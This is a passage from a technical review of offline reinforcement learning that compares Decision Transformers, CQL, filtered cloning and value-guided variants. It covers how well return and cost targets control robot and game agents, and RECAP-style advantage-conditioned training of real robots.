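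Bhargava and colleagues repeated this with all three robots. The Decision Transformer's average barely changed, from 77.5 to 76.6, while CQL's fell by about half, from 83.6 to 40.8. On Hopper, where CQL had failed almost completely in 2021, it scored 73.9, 83.1 and 42.4 on the three logs, with large differences between seeds. Most of the drop in its average came from the other two robots. Delayed rewards clearly hurt CQL, but the 2021 failure on Hopper seems partly due to the implementation.

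The test is also somewhat unfair to value learning. When all the reward comes at the end, its size depends on everything that happened earlier, so a value function given only the current state cannot predict it accurately. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add results from Maze2D, where a simulated point moves through a maze and the reward depends only on the current state. There CQL scored higher than the Decision Transformer with both dense and sparse rewards (19.9 against 6.7 with sparse rewards). But the maze also calls for stitching, which favours CQL, so it does not isolate the effect of sparse rewards either.

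### Filtered cloning as a rival

Bhargava and colleagues, who used plain cloning as their imitation baseline, concluded that the Decision Transformer is the best choice when rewards are sparse or the data is poor. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the same set-up and added filtered cloning with a small ordinary network. On the walking logs with delayed rewards, cloning the best 10% scored 78.2 on average and the Decision Transformer 75.4. The Decision Transformer also took about three times as long to train and had about twice as many parameters.

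These are the average scores over the nine walking logs:

| Experiment | Decision Transformer | CQL | Filtered cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 74.7 | 63.9 (older logs) | – | 47.7 |
| Emmons and colleagues | 74.7 (copied) | 80.6 | 74.0 | 51.9 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, usual rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | – | 38.7 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, delayed rewards | 76.6 | 40.8 | – | 38.7 |
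| Omori and colleagues, delayed rewards | 75.4 | 40.8 | 78.2 | 38.7 |

The two studies' measurements are consistent. Both found that the Decision Transformer does far better than CQL and plain cloning when rewards are delayed. Their recommendations differ because Omori and colleagues included a stronger baseline.

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine logs, but nearly all of its lead in the average comes from Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 71.6. On the other eight logs, its average lead is less than half a point. Bhargava and colleagues had also measured 82.2 for the Decision Transformer on Hopper medium-replay with the same settings. It is therefore fairer to call the results a tie than a win for filtered cloning, though even a tie counts against the Decision Transformer because it is the more complicated method.

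Moving rewards to the last step does not change an episode's total, so filtered cloning selects the same episodes whether or not rewards are delayed. Its score of 78.2 therefore also applies to the usual rewards, where the Decision Transformer scored 77.5 and CQL 83.6. On these logs, the Decision Transformer has no clear advantage over both filtered cloning and CQL in either reward setting.

Omori and colleagues' explanation is that, with a sparse reward, the return label does little more than mark which episodes are good. The theory leads to the same conclusion, because cloning the episodes above a threshold is success conditioning in Russo's sense, with "success" defined as a return in the top 10%, and a Decision Transformer with a high target approximates a similar policy. Filtering also shares the Decision Transformer's weakness with lucky returns, since it keeps episodes that scored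 well by chance.

Omori and colleagues did report one result in favour of learning from all the data. When they trained the Decision Transformer only on the best 10% of episodes, its average on the walking logs fell from 75.4 to 72.9. The transformer therefore seems to learn something useful from poor episodes, as it did on Atari, although results varied widely between seeds. They limit their doubts to robotic tasks with direct sensor readings, and did not test games played from images, where filtered cloning had failed in 2021.

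### Human demonstrations and noise

The source of the data can reverse the ranking of methods. In Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as lifting a cube or moving a can, some logs come from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of training, so they mix successes and failures. On two tasks with such logs and sparse rewards, Bhargava and colleagues measured average success rates of 88% for the Decision Transformer, 57% for plain cloning and 30% for CQL. Omori and colleagues got 89% with filtered cloning.

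Other Robomimic logs come from people who steered the arm by remote control. On these, plain cloning beat the Decision Transformer and CQL at every level of operator skill. Trained on the most proficient operator's logs, plain cloning succeeded in 91% of trials, the Decision Transformer in 83% and CQL in 46%. With logs from the least skilled group, the rates were 60%, 52% and 6%.

To find out why, Bhargava and colleagues trained the same transformer without return labels. Both versions received only one step of history. On machine-generated data for the can task with sparse rewards, the labels raised the success rate from 49% to 93%. On the proficient operator's demonstrations of the same task, the rate was 95% without labels and 96% with them. The human demonstrations all had the same return, so the label carried no information. On a harder task called Square, the transformer succeeded about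 half the time with or without labels, while an ordinary network trained by plain cloning reached 79%. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the human datasets are too small for a transformer.

The return label becomes useful again if poor data enters the log. Doubling the logs by adding random behaviour lowered the scores of the Decision Transformer and CQL by less than 10% on average, and lowered those of plain cloning by more. CQL's average hides large changes in both directions. On the human demonstrations, its success rate fell by nearly 100% on the cube task and almost doubled on the can task. Adding episodes to the walking logs from highest return to lowest never made the Decision Transformer worse, but it sometimes made CQL worse. However, CQL needed less high-return data, reaching its best score with the top 5% of episodes, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%.

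Because the simulators are deterministic, none of these experiments tests the weakness for lucky returns. Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the agent's actions, but only during evaluation, so no return in the training logs was high because of it. Their experiment therefore tests how well a policy copes with disturbances, but not whether luck in the data misleads it. All three methods declined by similar amounts with moderate noise and good training data, while CQL held up best with stronger noise and poorer data. The Atari logs do contain some randomness, because the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, but Bhargava and colleagues followed earlier work in switching this off for evaluation.

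### Tuning by trial

Offline learning is meant for situations where few trials are practical, but most published scores depend on many trials. Researchers train policies with various settings, run them in the simulator and report the best score. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that scores from different papers are often not comparable, because they reflect how much tuning each team did as well as how good the method is.

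The Decision Transformer has an extra setting to tune, the target return. Emmons and colleagues chose it separately for each task, as Chen and colleagues had done, and used values between 40 and 110 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Prediction error on held-out data, which is commonly used to choose settings in supervised learning, can be an unreliable guide to the other settings. On a simulated kitchen robot, Emmons and colleagues found that settings with nearly identical errors could differ by a factor of 1.4 in return.

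Jackson and colleagues propose counting the trials used to choose a policy. They fix a range of settings for each method, train 20 policies with settings drawn from that range, and simulate an engineer who can test eight of them for a limited number of episodes. The method's score is the true average return of the policy the engineer would pick. At first, more testing does not always lead to a better choice, because some policies with a mediocre average occasionally produce an excellent episode and can look better than reliably good ones after a few trials.

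No method did well on all nine of Jackson and colleagues' datasets, which included mazes, robot hands and walking robots. The strongest existing methods were ReBRAC and IQL. ReBRAC learns a Q-function and penalises departures from the recorded actions. IQL learns values without taking a maximum over unrecorded actions, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of the general algorithm they built from earlier methods because they judged that its performance did not justify its complexity. Matching CQL, the main baseline in most of these comparisons, therefore no longer puts a method among the best.

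### Scores in 2026

The highest scores for decision transformers now come from versions that use a value function. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on D4RL. On the nine locomotion datasets, the original Decision Transformer averages 76.2, IQL 76.5 and CQL about 77. An earlier variant that uses value functions to guide training reaches 84.1, and the paper's own method reaches 86.3. Wang and colleagues report that their version, which removes the redundant return tokens and has no value function, is competitive with value-guided variants.

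At run time, a Decision Transformer conditions on a history it produced itself, which may come to differ from anything in the logged data. In a maze task, Gautam and colleagues found that a separate network's predictions of the next state became unusually inaccurate during an episode and often stayed that way. Their model therefore predicts the next state as well as the action, using the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of history in parallel. It discards any history length whose recent next-state errors exceed the 95th percentile of errors on held-out recordings. A value function trained with IQL then chooses among the actions proposed using the remaining lengths.

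The gains are largest in mazes, which require long routes and stitching. On a medium-sized Maze2D task, the original Decision Transformer scores 8.2, CQL 41.8 and the new method 66.1. But the original does better than CQL's value learning on a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, averaging 32.2 against 15.6. Gautam and colleagues trained their own method with three seeds and took most of the other scores from earlier papers, so their comparisons have the problems that Jackson and colleagues describe. On the hardest of the three AntMaze tasks they report, only IQL scores higher than the new method, with 70 against 60.

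## Measurements of control: does the agent obtain the return it is asked for?

Most benchmark scores come from runs with a single high target return, so they show how well a policy does at that target but not whether it would obtain less with a lower one. If the target works as a control, the same network should obtain a return of 30 when the target is 30 and 60 when it is 60. Researchers test this by varying the target and comparing it with the return the agent obtains.

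### The 2021 test

Chen and colleagues ran their trained models with a wide range of target returns on Atari games and on walking-robot tasks, using models trained on the medium-replay logs for the latter. Target and obtained return were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Correlation is a weaker result than a match, because an agent that always obtained half the target return would still have a correlation of 1.

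Chen and colleagues report that, on Seaquest, the model could also obtain more than the best return in its training data when asked to, and they took this as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. Some or all of this apparent extrapolation may be a difference in units. Their appendix lists a target of 1,450 for Seaquest, about five times the best recorded return, so that best return was about 290. Yet their behaviour clone, which has no return token, averaged 969 on the same game, and an imitator is unlikely to average more than three times its best example. DQN agents normally train with each reward capped at 1, so the recorded returns may be sums of capped rewards, while the evaluation scores are in game points.

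### Measuring the gap

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, put a number on the mismatch. They raised the target in steps of 100 reward points from the bottom to the top of each robot's range, ran 30 episodes per target, and converted everything to the usual scale, where an expert scores 100. The error is the root mean square of the differences,

M = √( (1/n) Σ (obtainedⱼ − targetⱼ)² ),

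where the sum runs over the n targets. Some of their results on the walking logs are:

| Log | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Walker medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Average of nine logs | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

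RADT adds attention layers to make the model more sensitive to the return. QT trains the model both to imitate and to choose actions with high Q-values. Q-Align DT is Yang and Zhang's own method.

An agent that ignored the target and always scored 42.6, the Decision Transformer's usual score on HalfCheetah medium, would have an error of 29.8 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The measured error of 29.2 is almost the same, and Yang and Zhang report that models on HalfCheetah hardly react to the target.

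But the measure also penalises an agent that cannot reach the higher returns requested. An agent that matched every request up to 42.6, and scored 42.6 on every request above that, would still have an error of 25.1 on this log. Q-Align DT can reach 65.3, and matching every request up to that score would give an error of 11.8, close to its measured 12.4. Much of its advantage on this log therefore comes from being able to reach higher returns. The medium-expert log is a cleaner test of control, because even the Decision Transformer can score 86.8 there. Matching every request up to that score would give an error of about 3, but the Decision Transformer's error is 19.8.

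The Walker result conflicts with the 2021 plot, which showed an almost perfect match on the same kind of log. The wider range of targets can't fully explain the difference, since an agent that obtained the return it was asked for, up to the Decision Transformer's published scores on this log, would have an error of at most 11. Control may depend on details of training that neither paper isolates.

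QT outscores the Decision Transformer on all nine logs, but its average error in matching the requested return is much larger, because training towards high Q-values makes it perform well even when the user asks for a low return.

### Training the model to respect the order of requests

Q-Align DT also uses a Q-function, but to compare requests. During training, the model predicts one action for the recorded return-to-go and another after a random amount is added to every return token. The Q-function then rates both actions. Training adds a penalty only if the higher request led to the lower-rated action, and the penalty equals the difference between the ratings. For example, if the mail robot takes the direct route (rated 8) when asked for 7 and the yard (rated 7) when asked for 8, the penalty is 1.

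This penalty enforces the order of the outcomes, not their size. It is zero for an agent that ignores the target, because the agent's two actions are identical. The ordinary imitation loss, which Yang and Zhang keep, must therefore link the target to actual returns. They also add a small convolution layer before the attention step. Without this layer, the average error on the three medium logs rises from 9.2 to 14.2, while the best score barely changes.

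The Q-function is trained by bootstrapping, with targets that use the action the model would take next if asked for somewhat more than the recorded return. Without this increase, the Q-function stays close to the value of the behaviour policy, and control gets worse, mainly at low target returns. With a large increase, training resembles Q-learning and can become unstable. The method therefore improves control by bringing back bootstrapped value learning, which the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid.

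### One return token or many

The convolution result suggests that how the target enters the network affects control. Wang and colleagues argued that the older return tokens are redundant because they only repeat past rewards, and found that how the target enters the network also affects scores.

On Hopper medium, hiding the older tokens raised the score only from 68.3 to 69.1. Removing return tokens from the sequence and using the latest target to rescale the network's output raised the score to 99.4. On the game 2048, all three versions won equally often. Wang and colleagues compared scores without varying the target, so their experiments don't show whether the new design also obtains returns closer to the target.

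The model treats each drop in the target as a reward, so older target tokens can mislead it when a user changes the target. For example, if a robot has a target of 60 and earns 1, its next target should be 59. If the user lowers the target to 40 instead, a model that sees the whole sequence will treat the last step as having earned 20. A model that sees only the latest target cannot make this error. Wang and colleagues note, however, that earlier goals may carry information that the latest one lacks if an outside party sets the goals by a rule that the agent can't observe.

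### A second token for costs

A single number cannot express a request such as "go fast, but leave the track at most ten times". Safe reinforcement learning therefore records a *cost* at each step alongside the reward, and aims to maximise the average return while keeping the average total cost below a limit. Most offline methods fix the limit before training, so changing it requires training a new model.

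Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the model a token for the cost still to come, alongside the token for return. A user might ask for a return of 80 with a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the requested return and the cost of that step from the requested cost.

With the token alone, the model exceeded the cost limit every time on five simulated tasks where robots run or circle within boundaries, and its average cost was 4.4 times the limit. The requested return and cost can conflict. If the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a return of only 60, the data contain no example of earning 80 within that cost. A model asked for both may favour the return and exceed the cost limit.

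Liu and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding relabelled episodes to the log. They pick an impossible pair of requests, such as a return of 80 within a cost limit of 10, and copy the best recorded episode that stays within the limit. If that episode earned 60 at a cost of 8, they add 20 to every return-to-go in the copy and 2 to every cost-to-go, so that its labels match the request. The model learns to respect the limit and earn what it can when it can't satisfy both requests. This deliberately gives up accuracy in the return to gain accuracy in the cost. They also make the policy choose its actions with some randomness, because a deterministic policy was more prone to violations.

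The full method stayed within the limit on all five tasks, at 0.72 times the allowed cost on average. Its average reward was 83 on a scale where the best recorded episode scores 100, compared with 71 for cloning only the safe episodes. Without relabelling, the average cost was 1.54 times the limit, and it kept rising as the user asked for more reward. Liu and colleagues also varied the requested cost on a single trained model. The actual cost followed the requested cost and stayed below it, levelling off when the request exceeded the highest cost in the data.

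The dataset was favourable to the method. Liu and colleagues collected it with an agent whose cost limit they gradually raised, then thinned it so that episodes covered the range of costs and rewards evenly. They also removed rare episodes that achieved high reward at low cost by luck, which relabelling would otherwise have copied.

### Matching a limit and staying under it

The model learns to match the cost limit, when it only needs to stay within it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training by prediction treats the return and cost tokens alike, although the user wants as much return as possible and accepts any cost up to the limit. A model that aims for the limit leaves no margin, so even small errors can push the cost above it.

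They also extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee to requests for both a return and a cost. The bound has the same form, but α is now the probability that an episode has both the requested return and the requested cost. If 5% of episodes have the right return, 5% have the right cost and the two are independent, α is 0.25%, so 1/α is 400, compared with 20 for the return alone. Where speed increases both reward and cost, safe episodes with high returns will be even rarer. As written, the theorem limits only how far the cost falls below the request, which is the harmless direction. The same reasoning should also limit how far the cost exceeds the request, because the cost of each step is capped.

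Bai and colleagues tested the Constrained Decision Transformer on 34 tasks, each with three cost limits. Its average cost exceeded the limit on 11 of them. It stayed within the limit on all five tasks from the 2023 paper, so the original result was reproduced but did not extend to harder settings. Eight of the failures were in Safety Gym, where tasks include steering a simulated point or car past hazards. On the worst of these, the cost was 3.45 times the limit. These figures are averages over limits and random seeds, so individual runs may still violate the limit on tasks where the average does not.

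Their own method, RCDT, keeps both tokens and changes the training in three ways:

- Episodes with high returns and costs below a reference level get more weight.
- A Q-function steers the model towards actions with high expected returns.
- A second value function estimates future cost, and the model pays λ times that estimate. After each update, λ rises if the estimated cost is above a reference level and falls if it is below.

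RCDT exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks and earned a higher average return in each of the three groups of tasks. On two of those five, it exceeded the limit by more than the older method did (2.14 times the limit against 1.78 on one, and 1.62 against 1.61 on the other). TraC, which trains a separate model for each limit, exceeded it on only 4 tasks, but with lower average returns.

The cost penalty depends on a learned estimate, which Liu and colleagues had tried to avoid. They pointed out that adding the same error to every estimated return does not change which action looks best, but a cost estimate has to be compared with a fixed limit. If the estimate is slightly too low, the agent becomes unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent becomes overly cautious. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty is still worth having, but it does not guarantee that the agent will keep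 to the requested cost.

### Inside a small decision transformer

Researchers have also looked inside the network to see what the return token does. Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained a model with one layer and two attention heads on a grid world with moving obstacles. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching a goal square, with less for taking longer, −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle, and 0 if time runs out first.

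The obtained return, plotted against the requested return, formed an S-shaped curve. The model was accurate at −1, at 0 and near 1, but not in between. When asked for 0.3, it obtained closer to 0.8. Bloom attributes this to the training data, where returns near 0.8 were far more common than returns near 0.3. Arriving a few steps early also adds little to the prediction loss compared with failing outright, so training does little to correct this.

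The token worked more like a switch between three behaviours than a gradual control. At 0.9, the agent avoided obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the goal. At −1, it still avoided the goal and the walls, but no longer avoided obstacles.

Bloom then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Replacing the first attention head's output made an agent asked for a return of −1 enter the goal when it approached from above, and replacing the second's made an agent asked for 0.9 run into obstacles. The second head's effect appears to depend on which token it attends to. Attending to the return token pushes the model towards moving forward. When the square ahead is occupied, the head attends to the state token instead, which removes that push and adds one against moving forward.

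Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The network was tiny, took only one time step as input, and lacked some standard components, which Bloom had removed to make it easier to analyse. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), studied a larger model that has to remember whether it was shown a key or a ball. It found a direction in the model's input vectors that represents which object was present, and altering that direction reversed what the model detected. The follow-up did not examine the return token, so it does not show whether the switching behaviour also occurs in larger models.

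### Asking for a moderate return

Anyone who wants moderate performance should first check that the log contains many episodes with moderate returns, then measure their model's curve of obtained against requested returns. If asking for 20 reliably produces 50, a user who wants 50 can ask for 20. This correction fails where the curve is flat, as on HalfCheetah, or where it jumps as the model switches from one behaviour to another. Measuring the curve also takes trials, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

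Yang and Zhang's measure compares averages, so it would rate an agent that scores 100 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest the same as one that always scores 50. Users therefore also need to look at the spread across episodes.

An agent that reliably obtains a return of 50 could earn it in different ways. HalfCheetah is a convenient case because its reward is mostly forward speed, so a moderate return means a moderate pace. Yang and Zhang used this relationship to make a trained model run at chosen speeds by changing only the target return. On a speed-matching task where a perfect score is close to 0, the model averaged −142 and the Decision Transformer averaged −765, while a method trained on that task averaged −122.

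On other tasks, moderate returns may come from partial failures. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, so many moderate returns in a log may come from episodes in which the robot hopped well and then fell. A model asked for such a return could learn to fall at the right moment. Similarly, Bloom's agent walked into obstacles when asked for a return of −1. A user who wants restrained behaviour therefore has to specify what to avoid, for example with a cost token set well below the true limit, and then measure whether the agent complies.

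## Larger systems: many games, learning from practice, and real robots

Most of these experiments used small networks, each of which learnt a single task from a fixed log. Researchers have also applied conditioning to larger models that play dozens of games, collect new data through their own actions, or control robots in homes and factories. The robot experiments have produced the most useful results in practice, but their models condition on a signal derived from a learned value function instead of a recorded return.

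### One model for many games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on about four billion steps of recorded play from 41 Atari games. The recordings covered the whole training of DQN agents, from unskilled to skilled play. Chen and colleagues had used half a million steps per game and a separate network for each. On the usual scale, where a human player scores 100, the typical score rose as the network grew from 10 million to 40 million to 200 million parameters. The largest network reached 126, while the recorded play averaged 101. It also outscored a behaviour clone with the same architecture. Lee and colleagues held back five more games to test how well the trained network could adapt to new ones.

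Setting a sensible target return by hand for each of 41 games would be tedious, so the model picks its own. Each step in its sequence starts with the screen, followed by the return-to-go and then the action. The network can therefore predict which returns are likely before it predicts an action. The program multiplies the predicted probability of each return R by

exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)),

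where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns and κ is 10. It then draws a return from the reweighted probabilities and conditions the action on it. If one return lies a fifth of the range above another, this factor is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large for the higher one. The weights have the same exponential form that Kumar, Peng and Levine used to choose targets. Returns that the network considers nearly impossible stay unlikely, so the target is usually high but plausible. The program also draws a new return at every step, so an agent that reaches an unexpectedly good position can raise its target.

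Lee and colleagues found that a multi-game version of CQL gained less from larger networks, which suggested that return-conditioning was the better way to use scale. But in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) changed the network and the loss function, and Q-learning then improved with size about as fast as return-conditioning did and scored higher. Its lead was largest when the recordings came from poor players, who averaged 51% of human level. This agrees with results on the smaller benchmarks, where return-conditioning needed good episodes to imitate.

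### Learning from practice

A model trained on a fixed log can improve for only one round. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) added further rounds in *Online Decision Transformer*. After training on a log, the model repeats a cycle that starts with playing an episode with a very high target, usually twice an expert's return. The program then replaces the targets in that episode with the returns-to-go the model obtained, adds the episode to a store of recent ones, and trains the model on samples from the store.

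The agent also has to keep trying new actions. For the walking robots, the original Decision Transformer outputs one fixed action for each input, so practice would mostly repeat what it already does. The online version instead outputs a probability distribution over actions. Ordinary training would narrow this distribution around the recorded actions, so Zheng and colleagues require its average entropy, a measure of spread, to stay above a floor. If the entropy falls below the floor, the training loss automatically gives more weight to spreading out the actions.

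The tests used eight logs from four simulated robots. After 200,000 steps of practice, the method's average score rose from 69.4 to 75.6, while IQL's rose from 74.0 to 74.7. Most of the method's improvement came from one log, Hopper medium, where the score rose by 31 points. The average gain on the other seven was under three points, and practice barely changed the scores on HalfCheetah, where decision transformers hardly react to the target. The simulators are also deterministic, so luck could not distort the relabelled returns.

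*Algorithm Distillation*, introduced by Laskin, Wang and colleagues in 2022, trains a transformer to improve at new tasks by using its context, without changing its weights. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and recorded each run from the first aimless episodes to the last competent ones. A transformer then learnt to predict the next action from a context that spanned several episodes, including their rewards. Because later episodes in these histories are better than earlier ones, the transformer has to predict improvement to predict well. In a new task, the context fills up with the model's own early attempts, and its next attempts get better. In one test, an agent that could see only its own position learnt to find an invisible goal in a grid. The improvement appeared only when the context was long enough to cover more than one episode. The method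 needs no target return, but it needs complete learning histories, which come from running reinforcement learning many times.

### A value function that watches a robot

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has combined conditioning with practice on physical robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It has a 4-billion-parameter language model that can process images, and another 860 million parameters that generate the movements. The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then used a procedure called RECAP to improve it on particular tasks, such as making espresso.

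A return-to-go would be a crude label for tasks that last several minutes. If the robot ground the beans well and then spilled the coffee, every earlier action would get the label of a failed episode. RECAP instead labels each action with its advantage, as Kumar, Peng and Levine did in 2019. This requires a value function.

A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every step has a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty. The value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left until success, or much lower if failure is likely. A separate network, with a smaller language model of 670 million parameters, learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible values into 201 intervals and predicts a probability for each.

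The value network trains on the returns that followed in the recordings, without bootstrapping, so it estimates how well the people and policies in those recordings, rather than the best policy, would do from a given state. Amin and colleagues say a Q-function trained on data from other policies could in principle support larger improvements, but they found the simpler estimate highly reliable.

During practice on a task, the advantage of an action is

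rewards over the next 50 steps + value 50 steps later − value now.

The robot acts 50 times a second, so this covers one second. Suppose the value network predicts that the task will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 930 after the next 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20. If it predicts 980, because the robot fumbled a sleeve, the advantage is −30. (For the initial training on demonstrations, the formula uses the whole rest of the episode. This is noisier but requires only one call to the value network.)

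### A label with two values

RECAP reduces the advantage to a short text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the action model receives before it generates the movement. The model learns from all the recordings, good and bad, and at run time the label is always positive.

Engineers set the threshold for a positive label separately for each task, so the label does not simply mean "better than average". About 30% of the demonstration data gets a positive label in the initial training, and usually about 40% of the robot's own attempts do in later practice. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. With a higher threshold, a positive label marks a larger improvement, but there are fewer positive examples to learn from. This is success conditioning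 in Russo's sense, with a positive label counting as success.

Advantage labels reduce the problem of luck but do not remove it. In the earlier gamble between a sure 5 and a one-in-five chance of 10, the data averaged 3.5. If the result comes after the 50-step window, a good value network rates the risky choice at its average of 2. The risky choice then has an advantage of −1.5 and the safe choice +1.5, so the labels are right. But if the result comes within the window, each lucky win has an advantage of 6.5. Lucky wins make up 10% of the data, so a threshold set at the top 10% would label only those wins as positive, and the model would always gamble. How much this matters for a robot depends on how much chance affects what happens within a second.

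Some of the data comes from experts, who can take over the practising robot by remote control to prevent a failure or show it how to recover from a mistake. RECAP labels all these corrections as positive, whatever the value network predicts, on the assumption that the expert acted well. Corrections help with large mistakes and with movements the robot would not discover by itself. They are less useful for improving speed, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts vary in quality.

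A complete run starts by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the task, all labelled positive. The robot then practises, the value network trains on all the data collected so far, and the action model trains on the same data with new labels. This cycle can repeat. In each round, both networks restart from their initial general training instead of from the previous round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

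### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares each final policy with the policy before practice, which had already learnt from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | New episodes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 unaided per round, two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
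| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

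The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Throughput on box assembly, though, fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

For varied laundry and espresso, these results do not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra human help. Half of the new espresso episodes included corrections, and Amin and colleagues did not train a model on the same data without advantage labels. T-shirt folding is a cleaner test because the robot practised entirely by itself, and throughput rose by 50%.

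They also used T-shirt folding to compare ways of learning from the same data and value function. *Advantage-weighted regression* imitates the recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those with a high advantage. This softer form of filtered behaviour cloning reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies than RECAP. PPO, a trust-region method, also performed far worse than RECAP. PPO normally trains on fresh data from the current policy, and it needed a very tight limit on each policy update to stay stable on stored data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how PPO would do with unlimited practice, which a physical robot can't get.

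Another experiment tested whether training could remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the existing policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text presents this as learning without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. T-shirt and shorts folding is therefore stronger evidence that practice alone is enough.

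### What remains of the original idea

Chen and colleagues presented the Decision Transformer as a way to avoid value functions. RECAP keeps the conditioning, but its labels come from a value network with hundreds of millions of parameters. Unlike in Q-learning, this network only scores actions that a person or robot has already taken. It is not used to search for the action with the highest estimate, so an overrated but untried action, such as taking the goods lift in the mail robot's building, cannot enter the training data.

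Conditioning then turns these judgements into a better policy. Large robot models often generate movements by *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and repeatedly shifts it until it forms an action. Such models do not readily give the probability of a finished action, which methods like PPO need, and this is the main practical reason for using conditioning instead. Conditioning needs only one extra input and the usual imitation training, and it can learn from poor attempts that a filter would discard.

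### Turning up the label

Conditioning on a positive label, like conditioning on success, changes the policy by an amount that nobody chose. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) showed how to adjust that amount at run time. They used *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation that makes pictures match a prompt more closely.

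During training, the program occasionally hides the label, so that one network learns both to imitate the data as a whole and to imitate only the good actions. When the network generates an action, it predicts two directions in which to shift the noise: v₀ without the label and v₊ with a positive label. The program combines them as

v = v₀ + w · (v₊ − v₀).

With w = 0 the policy imitates all the data, and with w = 1 it follows the label as usual. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the label makes. The distribution this aims for is

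π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · P(positive | s, a)ʷ,

where the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier one-step example, the behaviour policy picks the better action 10% of the time. If "positive" means success, guidance raises this to 31% with w = 1, 64% with w = 2 and 88% with w = 3. These match the results of one, two and three rounds of conditioning, but guidance requires no new data.

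Frans and colleagues proved that if the chance of a positive label rises with the advantage, increasing w never makes the policy worse as judged by the old policy's advantages. This guarantee is limited because a large w moves the agent away from the situations in which those advantages were measured. In their experiments, performance rose with w up to a point and then declined. Guidance did better than advantage-weighted regression, whose training signal often came from a few examples with very large weights. They also applied guidance to goal-conditioned models with no value function, and in some cases it doubled the success rate.

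The theorem explains less about w in one of their main set-ups, where the label is positive exactly when a learned Q-function gives the action an advantage of at least zero. The chance of a positive label is then either 0 or 1, and raising either to a higher power changes nothing, so an exact calculation would give the same policy for w = 5 as for w = 1. Any improvement at w = 5 must come from how the network approximates the formula. This does not apply to RECAP's labels, which also depend on what happened in the second after the action.

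Strong guidance can push actions outside the range the network has learnt. Suppose that, in some state, a robot's recorded speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network has learnt that speeds with a positive label follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 0.5. The ratio of the second distribution to the first grows as exp(0.5a), where a is the speed, so guidance with weight w produces a normal distribution with mean 0.5w. The average speed is 1 at w = 2, which is common in the data, but 5 at w = 10, which is faster than almost anything recorded. The chance of a positive label cannot exceed 1, so the real advantage of going faster must level off. The network cannot learn this because it has almost no examples at such speeds. Asking a Decision Transformer for a return far above those in its data causes the same problem.

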